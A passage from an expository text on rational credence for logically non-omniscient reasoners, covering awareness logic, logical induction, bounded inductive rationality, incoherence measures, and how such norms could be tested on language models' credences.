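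Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's logic of awareness, from the 1980s, does something similar for outright beliefs. In this logic, people implicitly believe whatever is true in all the worlds they consider possible, but explicitly believe only the part of it that they are aware of. That excuses people for not believing theorems they have never thought of, but not the logic student who is considering Peirce's law, unless awareness requires more than having the sentence in mind. Fagin and Halpern allow stricter readings, such as being able to work out within a certain time whether the sentence is true, which would excuse a student who needs more time than that.

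Skipper and Bjerring argue that some ways of avoiding logical omniscience replace it with another idealization, while others leave the reasoner with no logical competence. They instead consider what a reasoner can infer in a limited number of steps. Under a norm of this kind, a reasoner who can manage three steps must respect whatever follows within three steps, but can be uncertain of a theorem that takes twelve. The steps must be counted from a fixed starting point, because if the reasoner always had to respect every one-step consequence of their current credences, they would eventually have to accept the twelve-step theorem too.

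Norms that count sentences or steps have trouble with very long proofs. Hardly anyone would read the whole of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so most people would never consider all its sentences or work through all its steps. Yet someone who hears that the proof passed computer checks should be nearly certain of the result. Garber and Pettigrew can explain this easily, because on their accounts a person can learn from testimony that the axioms entail the hypothesis.

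### Estimates before there is a proof

These norms give better guidance on using a proof than on what to believe before having one. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) make this criticism in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, where they discuss proposals that suspend the rules of probability until someone proves the relevant implication. One of their examples is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. For someone who hasn't computed the digit, Hacking's norm permits the sensible credence of 0.1, but it also permits 0.9, as long as the credences for the other nine digits sum to 0.1.

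They also mention Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gap between primes, which tempted them to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2). A norm that deals only with established logical relations doesn't determine how far they should raise it.

In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed handling such cases with a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that estimates a mathematical quantity from arguments about it. The arguments don't have to be proofs. The estimator treats things as independent until it is given an argument about how they are related.

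For example, how many of the whole numbers from 1 to 60 are multiples of both 4 and 6? A quarter of them are multiples of 4 and a sixth are multiples of 6, so if these properties were independent, the answer would be 60 × 1/4 × 1/6 = 2.5. A second argument starts from the fact that every multiple of 4 or 6 is even. Half of the numbers are even, and among those, half are multiples of 4 and a third are multiples of 6. Assuming independence only among the even numbers gives 60 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 5, which is correct.

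The first estimate is wrong, but it can still be consistent with other estimates based on the same argument, because consistency is relative to the arguments the estimator has considered so far. There are 15 multiples of 4, so an estimator that puts the number of multiples of both 4 and 6 at 2.5 must, to be consistent, estimate that 12.5 multiples of 4 are not multiples of 6. With the second argument, those estimates become 5 and 10.

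In 2024 Christiano and colleagues added a condition about how estimates change. Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y from a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. The condition, which they call iterated estimation, is

$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

In the example, an estimator that has seen only the first argument must estimate that its answer after seeing both will be 2.5. If it estimated that the second argument would raise its answer, it should already have raised it. The scientist in Garber's table satisfies a similar condition. There is a 0.4 chance that h entails e, which would raise the credence in h to 0.75, and a 0.6 chance that it doesn't, which would lower the credence to 1/6. The weighted average is 0.4, the scientist's current credence in h.

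Estimators of this kind are still mostly specified rather than built. Christiano and colleagues found it hard to tell whether a given estimator meets the condition. They tried requiring accuracy on average instead, but ran into obstacles in two estimation problems. Someone could also skew the estimates by choosing which arguments to give the estimator, even if each estimate is consistent with the arguments given so far.

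### Whether a reasoner can escape by considering little

These norms require less of a person who has considered less. Under Personal Probabilism, a person who never works out how A, B and C are related can't have incoherent credences in them, so a lazy reasoner would seem to be beyond criticism.

Pettigrew replies that laziness can be irrational even when it doesn't make anyone's credences incoherent. He relies on the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes people expect to decide worse, and makes them expect to decide better if it might change their choice. Reasoning takes effort, so people ought to reason whenever the expected benefit outweighs that effort. By this rule, Savage's bettor ought to compute the digit of π whenever the expected gain outweighs the effort of computing it.

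The reply also fits ordinary judgments about who has an excuse for being unsure of a simple logical law. A beginner has a better excuse than a logic teacher, because the teacher could settle the matter in seconds, while the beginner might need an hour. If thinking took no time or effort, a reasoner ought to work out every logical truth, but would still not have to know every fact about the world, because observing it would still take time or effort. Pettigrew therefore keeps logical omniscience as a requirement for reasoners without limits.

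One weakness of Pettigrew's argument is that it gives overconfident people, who most need to check their beliefs, the least reason to do so. People calculate the expected benefit of checking from the credences they already have. A student with a credence of 0.5 in a claim expects that checking it would lower the Brier score by 0.25. A student with a credence of 0.99 in a false claim expects checking to lower the score by only 0.0099, although it would actually fall by 0.98.

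"Considered" is also vague. Pettigrew says that a person is bound by what is true in all the worlds they haven't ruled out, and that nothing can become true in all of them without the person realizing it. Sudoku seems to be a counterexample. Someone who has read the rules and the clues has apparently ruled out every grid that breaks a rule or contradicts a clue. A proper sudoku has only one solution, so only one grid is left, and Personal Probabilism would require the person to be certain of every square before filling any in.

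Pettigrew could answer that people rule out a grid only after checking that particular grid. By the same reasoning, though, someone who noticed that C means "A or B" would not rule out four worlds at once. Another option is to ask the player to respect each rule separately without seeing what the rules jointly imply. This form of local coherence gives up the protection against Dutch books that Hacking's norm was supposed to preserve.

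Jackson describes a similar range of views about evidence. At one extreme, what a person's evidence supports depends on what they see or could derive from it. At the other, it doesn't depend on their psychology at all. Jackson suspects the right view is somewhere in between, and a middle view of "considered" is plausible too. A relation that someone could see with a moment's thought should probably count as considered even if they haven't noticed it, but it isn't obvious how much thought is too much to require.

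### Conflicts between fragments of a mind

People can also consider each relevant proposition without considering them all together. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different beliefs on different occasions, so the contradiction didn't come up.

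Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo represent a person's degrees of belief as a family of credence functions, each of which guides the person in different circumstances. Many people hesitate when asked whether any English word ends in "mt", but agree at once that "dreamt" does. Suppose a person gives the first claim a credence of 0.2 and the second 0.99. Each number may fit everything else the person has in mind at the time. But the second claim entails the first. If the person trades tickets that pay 1 when a claim is true, at prices equal to these credences, a bettor can buy half a ticket on the first claim, sell half a ticket on the second, and gain at least 0.395.

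This person has done nothing wrong if the norm covers only what they have in mind at one moment, but they are incoherent if it covers everything they have considered that day. Elga and Rayo don't require people to be logically omniscient, but they think rationality often requires trains of thought that bring fragments together. Like Pettigrew, they treat thinking as a choice with an expected benefit. A person who is about to bet on the "mt" question should spend a few seconds searching for examples.

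Dividing a person's beliefs into fragments can excuse too many inconsistencies. If every proposition could have its own fragment, almost no credences would conflict. Anyone who excuses an inconsistency this way needs independent evidence of where the fragments begin and end, such as what the person can recall when asked different questions.

### What a language model has considered

Suppose a language model gives a credence of 0.7 to "8,051 is prime" and 0.9 to "8,051 equals 83 times 97". These claims can't both be true, so coherent credences in them add up to at most 1. If a norm covers only propositions that the reasoner has considered, whether these credences violate it depends on what the model has considered. This is a separate question from what counts as the reasoner, because even a whole product treated as one reasoner may not have considered every question it could answer.

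One reading is that the model has considered whatever training has stored in its weights. If it can define a prime number and multiply 83 by 97, it has everything it needs to see the conflict, and its answers are at fault however the user obtained them. This reading is very demanding, because being able to derive something is different from having derived it. A model that knows how to multiply could eventually factor any number, but it would be odd to say it had already considered every number's factors. As in the "dreamt" example, a model may also give a fact in response to one question and miss it in response to another.

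Another reading applies the standard only to claims present in the same session. If a user asks the two questions in separate sessions, neither session contains both claims, so the two answers do not violate the standard. If the user asks both in one session, the model has both claims in its context, and a capable model can be expected to know that a prime has no such factors. Its later answer should therefore take account of the earlier one.

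On the narrowest reading, a model has considered only what it works through in writing before it answers. If it writes that 83 times 97 is 8,051, concludes that 8,051 is not prime, and still gives a credence of 0.7 that 8,051 is prime, its answers violate the standard on any reading. If it accepts the product but never writes down that this makes 8,051 not prime, the same credence is acceptable on the narrowest reading, even within a single session.

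| How the two answers came about | Stored in the weights | Present in the session | Worked through in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions, connection not written out | Fault | No fault | No fault |
| Same session, connection not written out | Fault | Fault | No fault |
| Same session, connection written out | Fault | Fault | Fault |

The narrowest reading, which counts only what the model has written, is the easiest to apply because anyone can check the text. But a model does a great deal of computation that it never writes down, so the text may leave out connections that affected the answer. An operator could also avoid criticism by turning off written reasoning, since under this reading the model would then have considered nothing.

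Pettigrew's reply to the lazy reasoner gives us grounds to criticize a model that doesn't check the product of 83 and 97 when someone is relying on the answer. The multiplication takes very little computation, so failing to check it is hard to justify, even if the model's credences count as coherent. Uncertainty about the last digit of the smaller prime factor of a 600-digit number is much easier to justify when finding that factor would take far more computation than the answer is worth to the user.

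## Logical induction and coherence in the limit

Norms that cover only what a reasoner has considered allow a credence of 0.9 that a particular distant digit of π is a 7. To explain what is wrong with that credence, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) looks at how a reasoner's credences develop over time instead of at a single moment. The test is whether someone with limited computing power could keep making money forever by betting against them.

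### Proofs, prices and traders

This theory divides time into days. Each day a deductive process, which is any program that proves sentences one after another, adds to a list of proved sentences. The list on day n, written $D_n$, could for example contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Each day the reasoner also gives every sentence a credence, which serves as a price. On day n, anyone can buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence φ is true, at the price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$.

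A trader is a program that takes the history of prices up to the current day and outputs how many tickets to buy or sell. It has to be efficiently computable, meaning that it computes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

A trader's orders must also change gradually as prices change, because some sentences are about the prices themselves. One example is "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5". At any price below 0.5 the sentence is true and worth buying, and at any other price it is false and worth selling. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5 would trade at every price. If its orders change gradually, there must be a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

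Some tickets never pay out, since the axioms leave some sentences undecided. The theory therefore assigns a value to a trader's holdings in every world that is still plausible on day $n$. A plausible world assigns true or false to every sentence, respecting "and", "or" and "not" and making everything in $D_n$ true. As in Hacking's version of the Dutch book argument, many worlds are plausible at first, and proofs gradually rule them out.

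Let $V_n(w)$ be the value, in world w, of all the cash and tickets that a trader has accumulated by day n. The trader exploits the prices if the set

$$\{\,V_n(w) : n = 1, 2, 3, \dots \text{ and } w \text{ is plausible on day } n\,\}$$

is bounded below and unbounded above. In other words, there is a limit to how much the trader could ever have lost, but no limit to how much it could have gained.

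Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" has a price of 0.50 every day, a trader buys one ticket a day, and the proof arrives on day 5:

| Day | Paid so far | Net value if the sentence is true | Net value if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 2.00 | +2.00 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 2.50 | +2.50 | ruled out |
| 1,000 | 500 | +500 | ruled out |

The value never falls below −2 and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits these prices. If no proof ever arrived, the possible loss would keep growing along with the possible gain, so the trader would not exploit the prices.

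A trader can also profit from tickets that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten tickets on φ at 0.20 and ten on ψ at 0.30 cost 5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the tickets are worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

A sequence of prices $\mathbb{P}_1, \mathbb{P}_2, \mathbb{P}_3, \dots$ meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to the deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues present the criterion as a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books. It allows any finite loss, including the 1990 number theorist's sure loss of 0.05 on the Riemann hypothesis, and rules out only credences from which some efficient strategy could make unlimited money at limited risk.

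### What the criterion guarantees

The criterion implies several desirable properties. The proofs show that if the credences lacked any one of these properties, some trader could exploit them.

The credence in every sentence $\varphi$ converges to a limit, $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi)$. If the price of $\varphi$ kept falling below 0.4 and then rising above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 0.2 each time with no more than 0.4 at risk. The logical induction criterion rules out unlimited profit at bounded risk.

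These limits are fully coherent. They come from a single probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms, so every theorem has a limit of 1. Sentences that the axioms leave undecided have limits strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of one of these fell toward 0, a trader could buy one ticket when the price dropped below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on. The trader would spend at most 1 in total but hold an unlimited number of tickets that might all be worth 1.

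A program could easily become certain of every theorem in the limit by giving each sentence a credence of 0 and changing it to 1 on finding a proof. Abram Demski had also already published an algorithm in 2012 whose credences become coherent in the limit. Logical inductors are more interesting for the credences they give to sentences that have not yet been proved.

Suppose a program can quickly write out a list of theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \varphi_3, \dots$, although their proofs may be extremely long. Then

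$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

For example, suppose a slow computer program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but the axioms can't prove that it always does. Let $\varphi_n$ be the claim that it does so for input n. If the only way to prove $\varphi_n$ is to run the program, and this takes $2^n$ days, then proving $\varphi_{50}$ takes more than $10^{15}$ days. But for all large enough n, a logical inductor is nearly certain of $\varphi_n$ by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the next ones.

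The theorem is about lists, so it implies nothing about what credence a reasoner should have had in the Riemann hypothesis in 1990. A logical inductor eventually becomes certain of any single theorem, but its credence may be poor for an arbitrarily long time before then.

A logical inductor's credences also come to fit the logical relations between sentences it can't yet decide. If a program can quickly list groups of k sentences, with exactly one true sentence in each group, then for large n the credences in the nth group add up to nearly 1 on day n. In the example, the credences for outputs 0, 1 and 2 will add up to about 1 long before anyone can compute the output. The same holds for more complicated relations. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven credences will add up to about 3, even if the reasoner can't tell which three are true. Unlike local coherence,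 this result doesn't depend on choosing a maximum group size, but it holds only eventually.

Calibration requires additional conditions. Suppose a logical inductor gives a credence of about 0.8 to infinitely many sentences in a list, all of which the axioms decide. If the share of these sentences that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 0.8.

The share of true sentences may never approach any number, though. Suppose a list comes in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. Every sentence in a block makes the same claim, that a particular very distant digit of π is even, and each block uses a different digit. A credence of 0.5 in each sentence is sensible. But the latest complete block always makes up just over 90 percent of the list so far, so at the end of every block the share of true sentences is either above 90 percent or below 10 percent, and a good reasoner will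 look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result for sentences spaced far enough apart that a program can work out each answer before the next credence is due. For these sentences, the average difference between credence and truth shrinks to 0.

A logical inductor might assign credences to a list of claims that various distant digits of π are 7s. If no efficient method can pick out a part of the list where 7s are more or less common than one in ten, its credences approach 0.1. A ticket that pays 1 if a claim is true is then worth 0.1 on average, so a reasoner who kept selling such tickets for less, or buying them for more, would lose money steadily. If the reasoner paid 0.9, for example, a trader selling to it would gain an average of 0.8 per ticket.

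This provides the defense that Savage's bettor needed, because a limited reasoner would arrive at a credence of 0.1 by learning from such digits. The defense assumes that the digits are hard to predict. It also justifies a habit of betting rather than each single bet, since a logical inductor could give any one digit a credence of 0.9.

A further theorem concerns how credences change. For large n, today's credence is close to the credence that the reasoner expects to have later:

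$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \approx \mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big],$$

where $f(n)$ is a later day and $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the reasoner's expectation on day n. This resembles the condition that Christiano and colleagues imposed on heuristic estimators, but for logical inductors it follows from the absence of exploiting traders.

### An algorithm that meets the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. The algorithm lists all efficiently computable traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping the program when its time runs out. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scales down any order that could push a copy's losses past its budget.

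All of these copies belong to one trading firm. The copy of trader number k with budget b has weight $2^{-k-b}$ in the firm, and trader k joins on day k. The algorithm sets each day's prices so that the firm can gain at most $2^{-n}$ on day n in any world, so its total gain stays below 1.

To see how such prices can exist, suppose we raise the price of anything the firm wants to buy, up to 1, and lower the price of anything it wants to sell, down to 0. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only tickets that cost 1 and sells only tickets that cost 0, so it can't profit.

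Suppose there is only one sentence, with price p, and two traders whose budgets don't constrain them. The first buys 0.7 − p tickets and the second buys 0.4 − p, where a negative number means selling. Their total weights are 1/2 and 1/4, so the firm's demand is

$$\tfrac12(0.7 - p) + \tfrac14(0.4 - p) = 0.45 - 0.75p.$$

At a price of 0.6, the first trader's purchases cancel the second trader's sales. This price is a weighted average of their opinions.

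If any trader could exploit the prices, one of its copies could do so within a finite budget. The firm owns a fixed share of that copy, so the firm's gain would also be unlimited, but the prices keep that gain below 1. The other copies can lose at most 2 in total after weighting, so a copy with weight $2^{-k-b}$ can gain at most $3 \times 2^{k+b}$. For the hundredth trader with a budget of 1, that limit is about $7.6 \times 10^{30}$.

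So the algorithm's losses to each trader have a finite limit, but the limit is far too large to be useful. Finding the prices is also extremely slow, because the algorithm tries one set after another and checks each against every way of assigning true or false to the sentences that the firm trades. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also doesn't choose what to compute, so it doesn't settle Savage's question of whether computing a digit is worth the effort.

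### Why no finite record can show a violation

A logical inductor remains one if its credences are changed on only finitely many days. Someone could set every credence to 0 on day 23, including the credence in "1 + 1 = 2", and the sequence would still satisfy the criterion, because a trader's profit from that day, however large, would be finite.

A finite record of a reasoner's credences therefore cannot show whether the reasoner satisfies the criterion. If a reasoner has arbitrarily bad credences for a million days and uses the credences of a logical inductor from then on, the whole sequence is still a logical inductor. A reasoner could also have excellent credences for a million days and then violate the criterion by assigning a credence of 0.5 to "1 + 1 = 2" on every later day.

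The theorems about day n have the same weakness. They show that an error will be small from some day onward, but give no useful estimate of when. Early on, a logical inductor may violate even the simplest rules of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine one that on day 17 has a credence of 0.01 in ψ and 0.12 in "φ and ψ", so that the usual formula would give φ a probability of 1,200 percent given ψ.

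A logical inductor cannot be fully coherent on any finite day. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computer program can assign coherent credences to all the sentences of arithmetic, given the usual axioms. If one could, another program could go through the sentences in order, adding either the sentence or its negation each time while keeping the probability of the whole collection above zero. The result would be a consistent set of answers to every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies no program can produce. A program computes a logical inductor's credences for each day, so each day's credences are incoherent somewhere. The credences are coherent only in the limit, and no program can compute their limits.

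Mercier and colleagues show that a program can at least approach a coherent set of credences through a series of guesses. They consider this nearly useless, because no one ever knows how far off the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks. The objection by Mercier and colleagues applies to the limits of a logical inductor. It is less damaging to the theorems about day n, which describe credences that a program has computed, but those theorems don't establish how fast the error shrinks either.

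*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory of logical induction gives no upper bound on how well a reasoner with bounded computation could do, and no estimate of how much computation a given task needs. Without such estimates, nobody can use the theory to decide whether a particular reasoner has had enough time to fix a particular inconsistency.

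Garrabrant and colleagues point out that, even with unlimited time, no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also always approach certainty in a general claim as it confirms more and more cases. For instance, if the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, a logical inductor becomes confident that no contradiction will turn up in proofs of up to a million characters, or up to any other length. But it never approaches certainty that arithmetic is consistent, because the axioms can't prove their own consistency.

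### From credences to decisions

Logical induction is still a standard reference on uncertainty about unproved claims. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents it as one way to assign probabilities to such claims. The main extension of the idea is about decisions.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a series of choices. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, then receives the reward. It never learns what reward the other options would have given. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a recommended option and a promised reward.

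The agent is rational in this sense if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by taking the actions it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

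For example, suppose the agent can take either a sure payment of x or a ticket that pays the value of a distant binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the ticket and predicts a reward of 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the ticket pays 0.5 on average, which is more than predicted, so the agent can't reject the hypothesis forever. The agent therefore learns to take the ticket when x is below 0.5 and the sure payment when x is above 0.5.

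This standard takes much less computation to meet than the logical induction criterion. In each round, the agent holds an auction in which each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the ticket loses 0.4 on average each time it wins the auction, so a wealth of 4 lasts for about ten wins. Small allowances let it bid again later, in case it has become more reliable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses. The ratio between the two can grow as slowly as one likes.

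If every round has an option that guarantees some minimum reward, and the agent can identify that option efficiently, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that minimum. So if the agent can always walk away, nobody can keep taking money from it. But the standard does not require the agent's estimates to be coherent. Oesterheld and colleagues list as an open question whether a modified version could imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

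The Dutch book theorem assumes that an agent will accept any bet at its own prices. An agent that learns which bets to decline can protect itself in the long run without making its credences coherent, so the threat of losing money is a weaker reason for coherence than the theorem suggests.

The guarantees are again about the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell people what odds to accept today on Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Their agent must learn to treat the binary digits of π as fair coin tosses, but it need not do so at the start.

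### What could stand in for the days in a language model

Each day, a logical inductor gets more computing time and more proofs, and it revises the same set of credences. The closest counterparts in language models are the length of a model's reasoning, the stages of its training and the series of models that a company releases, but none of these matches the whole process. No theorem guarantees that any of them produces a logical inductor, so researchers can use the theory to design tests for a model but not to predict the results.

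A researcher can limit a model to 1,000 tokens of reasoning, then 2,000, then 4,000, and treat each limit as a day in logical induction. The theorem about sets of sentences in which exactly one is true suggests a test. The researcher could choose a long calculation whose answer is a single digit, ask the model in separate sessions for its credence in each of the ten possible digits, and check whether the sum of the ten credences gets closer to 1 as the limit rises.

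The theorem about expected changes suggests another test. An evaluator could record the model's credences in many claims after 1,000 tokens and again after 8,000. Individual credences should change, because the model has done more work. But if the average rises from 0.60 to 0.70, and does so again on a fresh set of similar claims, the rise is predictable. A trader could buy at the earlier credences, sell at the later ones and make 0.10 per claim on average.

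Good results at 8,000 tokens don't show what would happen at 80,000, and a model's maximum context length limits how long it can reason. A deeper problem with the comparison is that a logical inductor learns from how earlier claims turned out, whereas a model starts each session with the same weights and can repeat the same mistake every time. Reasoning longer about one question gives it no feedback on its earlier answers.

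Checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training, are a better match for the days in logical induction because the weights carry over what the model has learned. If developers train the model on questions with known answers, those answers serve as the deductive process.

The theorem about feedback suggests giving the model batches of new claims and recording its credences before it trains on the answers. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 claims that particular distant digits are 7s, the model's average credence is 0.15, and 100 of the claims are true. The model has overestimated by 0.05 per claim, and a trader who sold one ticket on each would gain 50. Chance typically shifts the number of true claims by only about 10, so this is a real bias. It should shrink in later batches, both overall and within any part of a batch that a simple rule picks out, such as the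 claims about even-numbered positions.

The digits of π are convenient because they are practically independent of one another, but forecasts of real events often aren't. If hundreds of questions depend on the same election, a model with sensible credences can look badly biased, just as a good reasoner does with the blocks of repeated claims about π.

Even steady improvement across all checkpoints would not show anything about the limit, because training ends. Errors could also remain on kinds of questions that the batches didn't include. Developers usually change the goal of training partway through, from predicting text to earning high ratings, so early and late checkpoints may not be stages of a single learning process.

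Outsiders can test successive model releases without access to their training. A tester could keep a private list of true and false claims about long computations, ordered by difficulty. Based on the theory, the tester would check whether each new model can tell true claims from false ones further down the list than the previous model could, before it can do the computations in full. The list needs false claims because a model that agreed with everything would otherwise pass.

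Releases are the weakest match. A company may build a new model with a different design and different data, and the new model need not start from the old one's credences. A trader who buys from one model and sells to the next may just be dealing with two reasoners with different credences. There are also few releases to compare, so an apparent trend could easily be due to chance.

Published answers also complicate comparisons between models. A model whose training data includes the news of November 2026 should be almost certain of the Riemann hypothesis, while an older model had to estimate its probability. The jump in credence comes from news of the proof in the newer model's training data, so it doesn't show that the older model's credence was too low.

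A tester who wants a standard that a model can fail has to make the criterion finite. The tester can fix a list of trading strategies, a budget for each, the number of questions and the largest acceptable profit before the test begins. For example, a model might fail if any of 20 simple strategies, each with a budget of 10, makes a profit of more than 30 on 1,000 questions. But the tester has to justify these numbers on grounds other than the logical induction criterion, which allows a logical inductor to lose any finite amount.

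## Measuring how incoherent a set of credences is

A finite set of credences can be slightly or badly incoherent, even though no finite record of credences can violate the logical induction criterion. Researchers have proposed several measures of how incoherent a set of credences is, and these measures can rank the same two reasoners in opposite orders.

### Arbitrage profit and the nearest coherent credences

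Arbitrage profit is the most that a bettor can be sure of winning per unit of total stake. To calculate it, let $u_i$ be the number of tickets on proposition $A_i$ that the bettor buys and $v_i$ the number that the bettor sells, all at the reasoner's price $c_i$. As before, $w_j(A_i)$ is 1 if $A_i$ is true in world $w_j$ and 0 if it is false. The bettor solves a linear program, choosing numbers $u_i$ and $v_i$ that are not negative so as to make $t$ as large as possible, subject to

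$$\sum_i (u_i - v_i)\,\big(w_j(A_i) - c_i\big) \ge t \ \text{ for every world } w_j, \qquad \sum_i (u_i + v_i) \le 1.$$

The first condition requires a profit of at least $t$ in every world, and the second limits the total stake to 1. The largest possible $t$ is the arbitrage profit.

Andrews and Sarkar prove that the same number is also a distance. It equals

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_i\ \Big|\,c_i - \sum_j \pi_j\, w_j(A_i)\Big|,$$

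where $\pi$ can be any probability distribution over the worlds. In other words, suppose we want to make the credences coherent while keeping the largest single adjustment as small as possible. The size of that adjustment is the arbitrage profit.

One half of the proof is easy. Suppose some coherent credences each differ from the reasoner's by at most $d$. If the bets are priced at the coherent credences, every bundle has an expected profit of zero under those credences. Changing each price by at most $d$ raises the expected profit by at most $d$ per unit of stake, so no bundle can guarantee a profit of more than $d$ per unit of stake.

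The other half uses an imagined opponent who chooses the weights on the worlds to keep the bettor's expected profit low. If the opponent chooses first, the bettor puts the whole stake on the proposition whose price is furthest from its probability, and expects to win exactly that gap. The opponent therefore does best by choosing the weights that make the largest gap as small as possible. By the minimax theorem, a bettor who chooses first can expect just as much whatever the weights are, and so can win at least that much in every world.

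In Andrews and Sarkar's stock example, the credences in the two parts, 0.4000 and 0.3833, add up to 0.0334 less than the credence of 0.8167 in the whole. Raising the credence in each part by a third of that difference, 0.0111, and lowering the credence in the whole by the same amount closes the gap. Smaller adjustments would not be enough. The bettor's sure profit is also 0.0111.

The profit is smaller than the gap because the correction is spread over three credences. If the sum of the credences in A and not-A differed from 1 by the same 0.0334, the correction would be spread over only two, and the profit would be 0.0167.

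We can also use the distance to limit how much incoherence rounding can cause. Rounding to four decimal places moves a credence by at most 0.00005, so the arbitrage profit against a coherent reasoner who rounds this way is at most 0.00005. For a reasoner who rounds to whole percentages, the limit is 0.005.

### Other ways to limit the bets

The total stake is only one of the quantities a measure can hold fixed. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, treat each bet as an investment by both sides and divide the sure loss by the amount one side puts at risk. When a ticket changes hands for 0.60, the buyer risks 0.60 and the seller risks 0.40, for a stake of 1. A measure can divide by the reasoner's risk, the bettor's risk or the stake, using either the total over all the bets or the largest single amount. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent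 Credences*, compare the six resulting measures.

Suppose a reasoner has credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A. A bettor who sells the reasoner one ticket on each is sure to win 0.10. The six measures give:

| Sure loss divided by | Total over the bets | Largest single bet |
|---|---|---|
| What the reasoner risks | 0.091 | 0.167 |
| What the bettor risks | 0.111 | 0.200 |
| The stake | 0.050 | 0.100 |

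Arbitrage profit is the 0.050 in the bottom row.

De Bona and Staffel prefer to use stakes because the measures based on risk handle logical truths badly. A reasoner who sells a ticket on a logical truth for 0.90 risks 0.10, and one who sells it for 0.50 risks 0.50. Both are certain to lose everything they risk, so dividing the loss by the amount risked gives 1 in both cases, although a credence of 0.90 is much closer to the correct credence of 1.

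They also prefer to limit the stake on each bet to 1 instead of limiting the total stake. The sure loss then equals the Manhattan distance to the nearest coherent credences, which is the sum of the adjustments needed to reach them. With a limit on the total stake, the bettor does best by concentrating on the worst error, so the other errors don't affect the score. For example, suppose one reasoner has credences of 0.6 and 0.5 in a claim and its negation, and is coherent about nine other unrelated claims. A second reasoner makes the same error about all ten. The arbitrage profit is 0.05 in both cases, but the Manhattan distances are 0.1 and 1.

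Arbitrage profit is therefore suitable for finding the worst inconsistency in a set of answers, but the Manhattan distance is better for measuring the set's total inconsistency.

### Squared and logarithmic measures

Another measure is the sum of the squared adjustments. For credences of 0.6 and 0.5 this is 0.005, which is how much the summed Brier score improved in both worlds when the reasoner moved to 0.55 and 0.45. In general, the squared distance to the nearest coherent credences is the largest improvement in the Brier score that any other credences could guarantee. The reasoner could have avoided that much inaccuracy without knowing any more about the world.

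Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a logarithmic market maker, a trading system that lets a trader move a price and pays according to the logarithm of the change. A trader who moves the price of A from c to p receives ln(p/c) if A is true and ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)) if A is false, where a negative amount is a loss. The degree of incoherence is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by moving the reasoner's prices. For a credence of a in A and b in not-A, it is

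$$-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

With credences of 0.6 and 0.5, the trader moves the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45 and makes about 0.010 whether or not A is true.

This measure is also the distance from the credences to the closest coherent ones, where distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from information theory. For a credence of c and a coherent credence of p in the same proposition, the divergence is p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)). If we add up the divergences for all the propositions and choose the coherent credences that make the total smallest, that total equals the trader's guaranteed profit.

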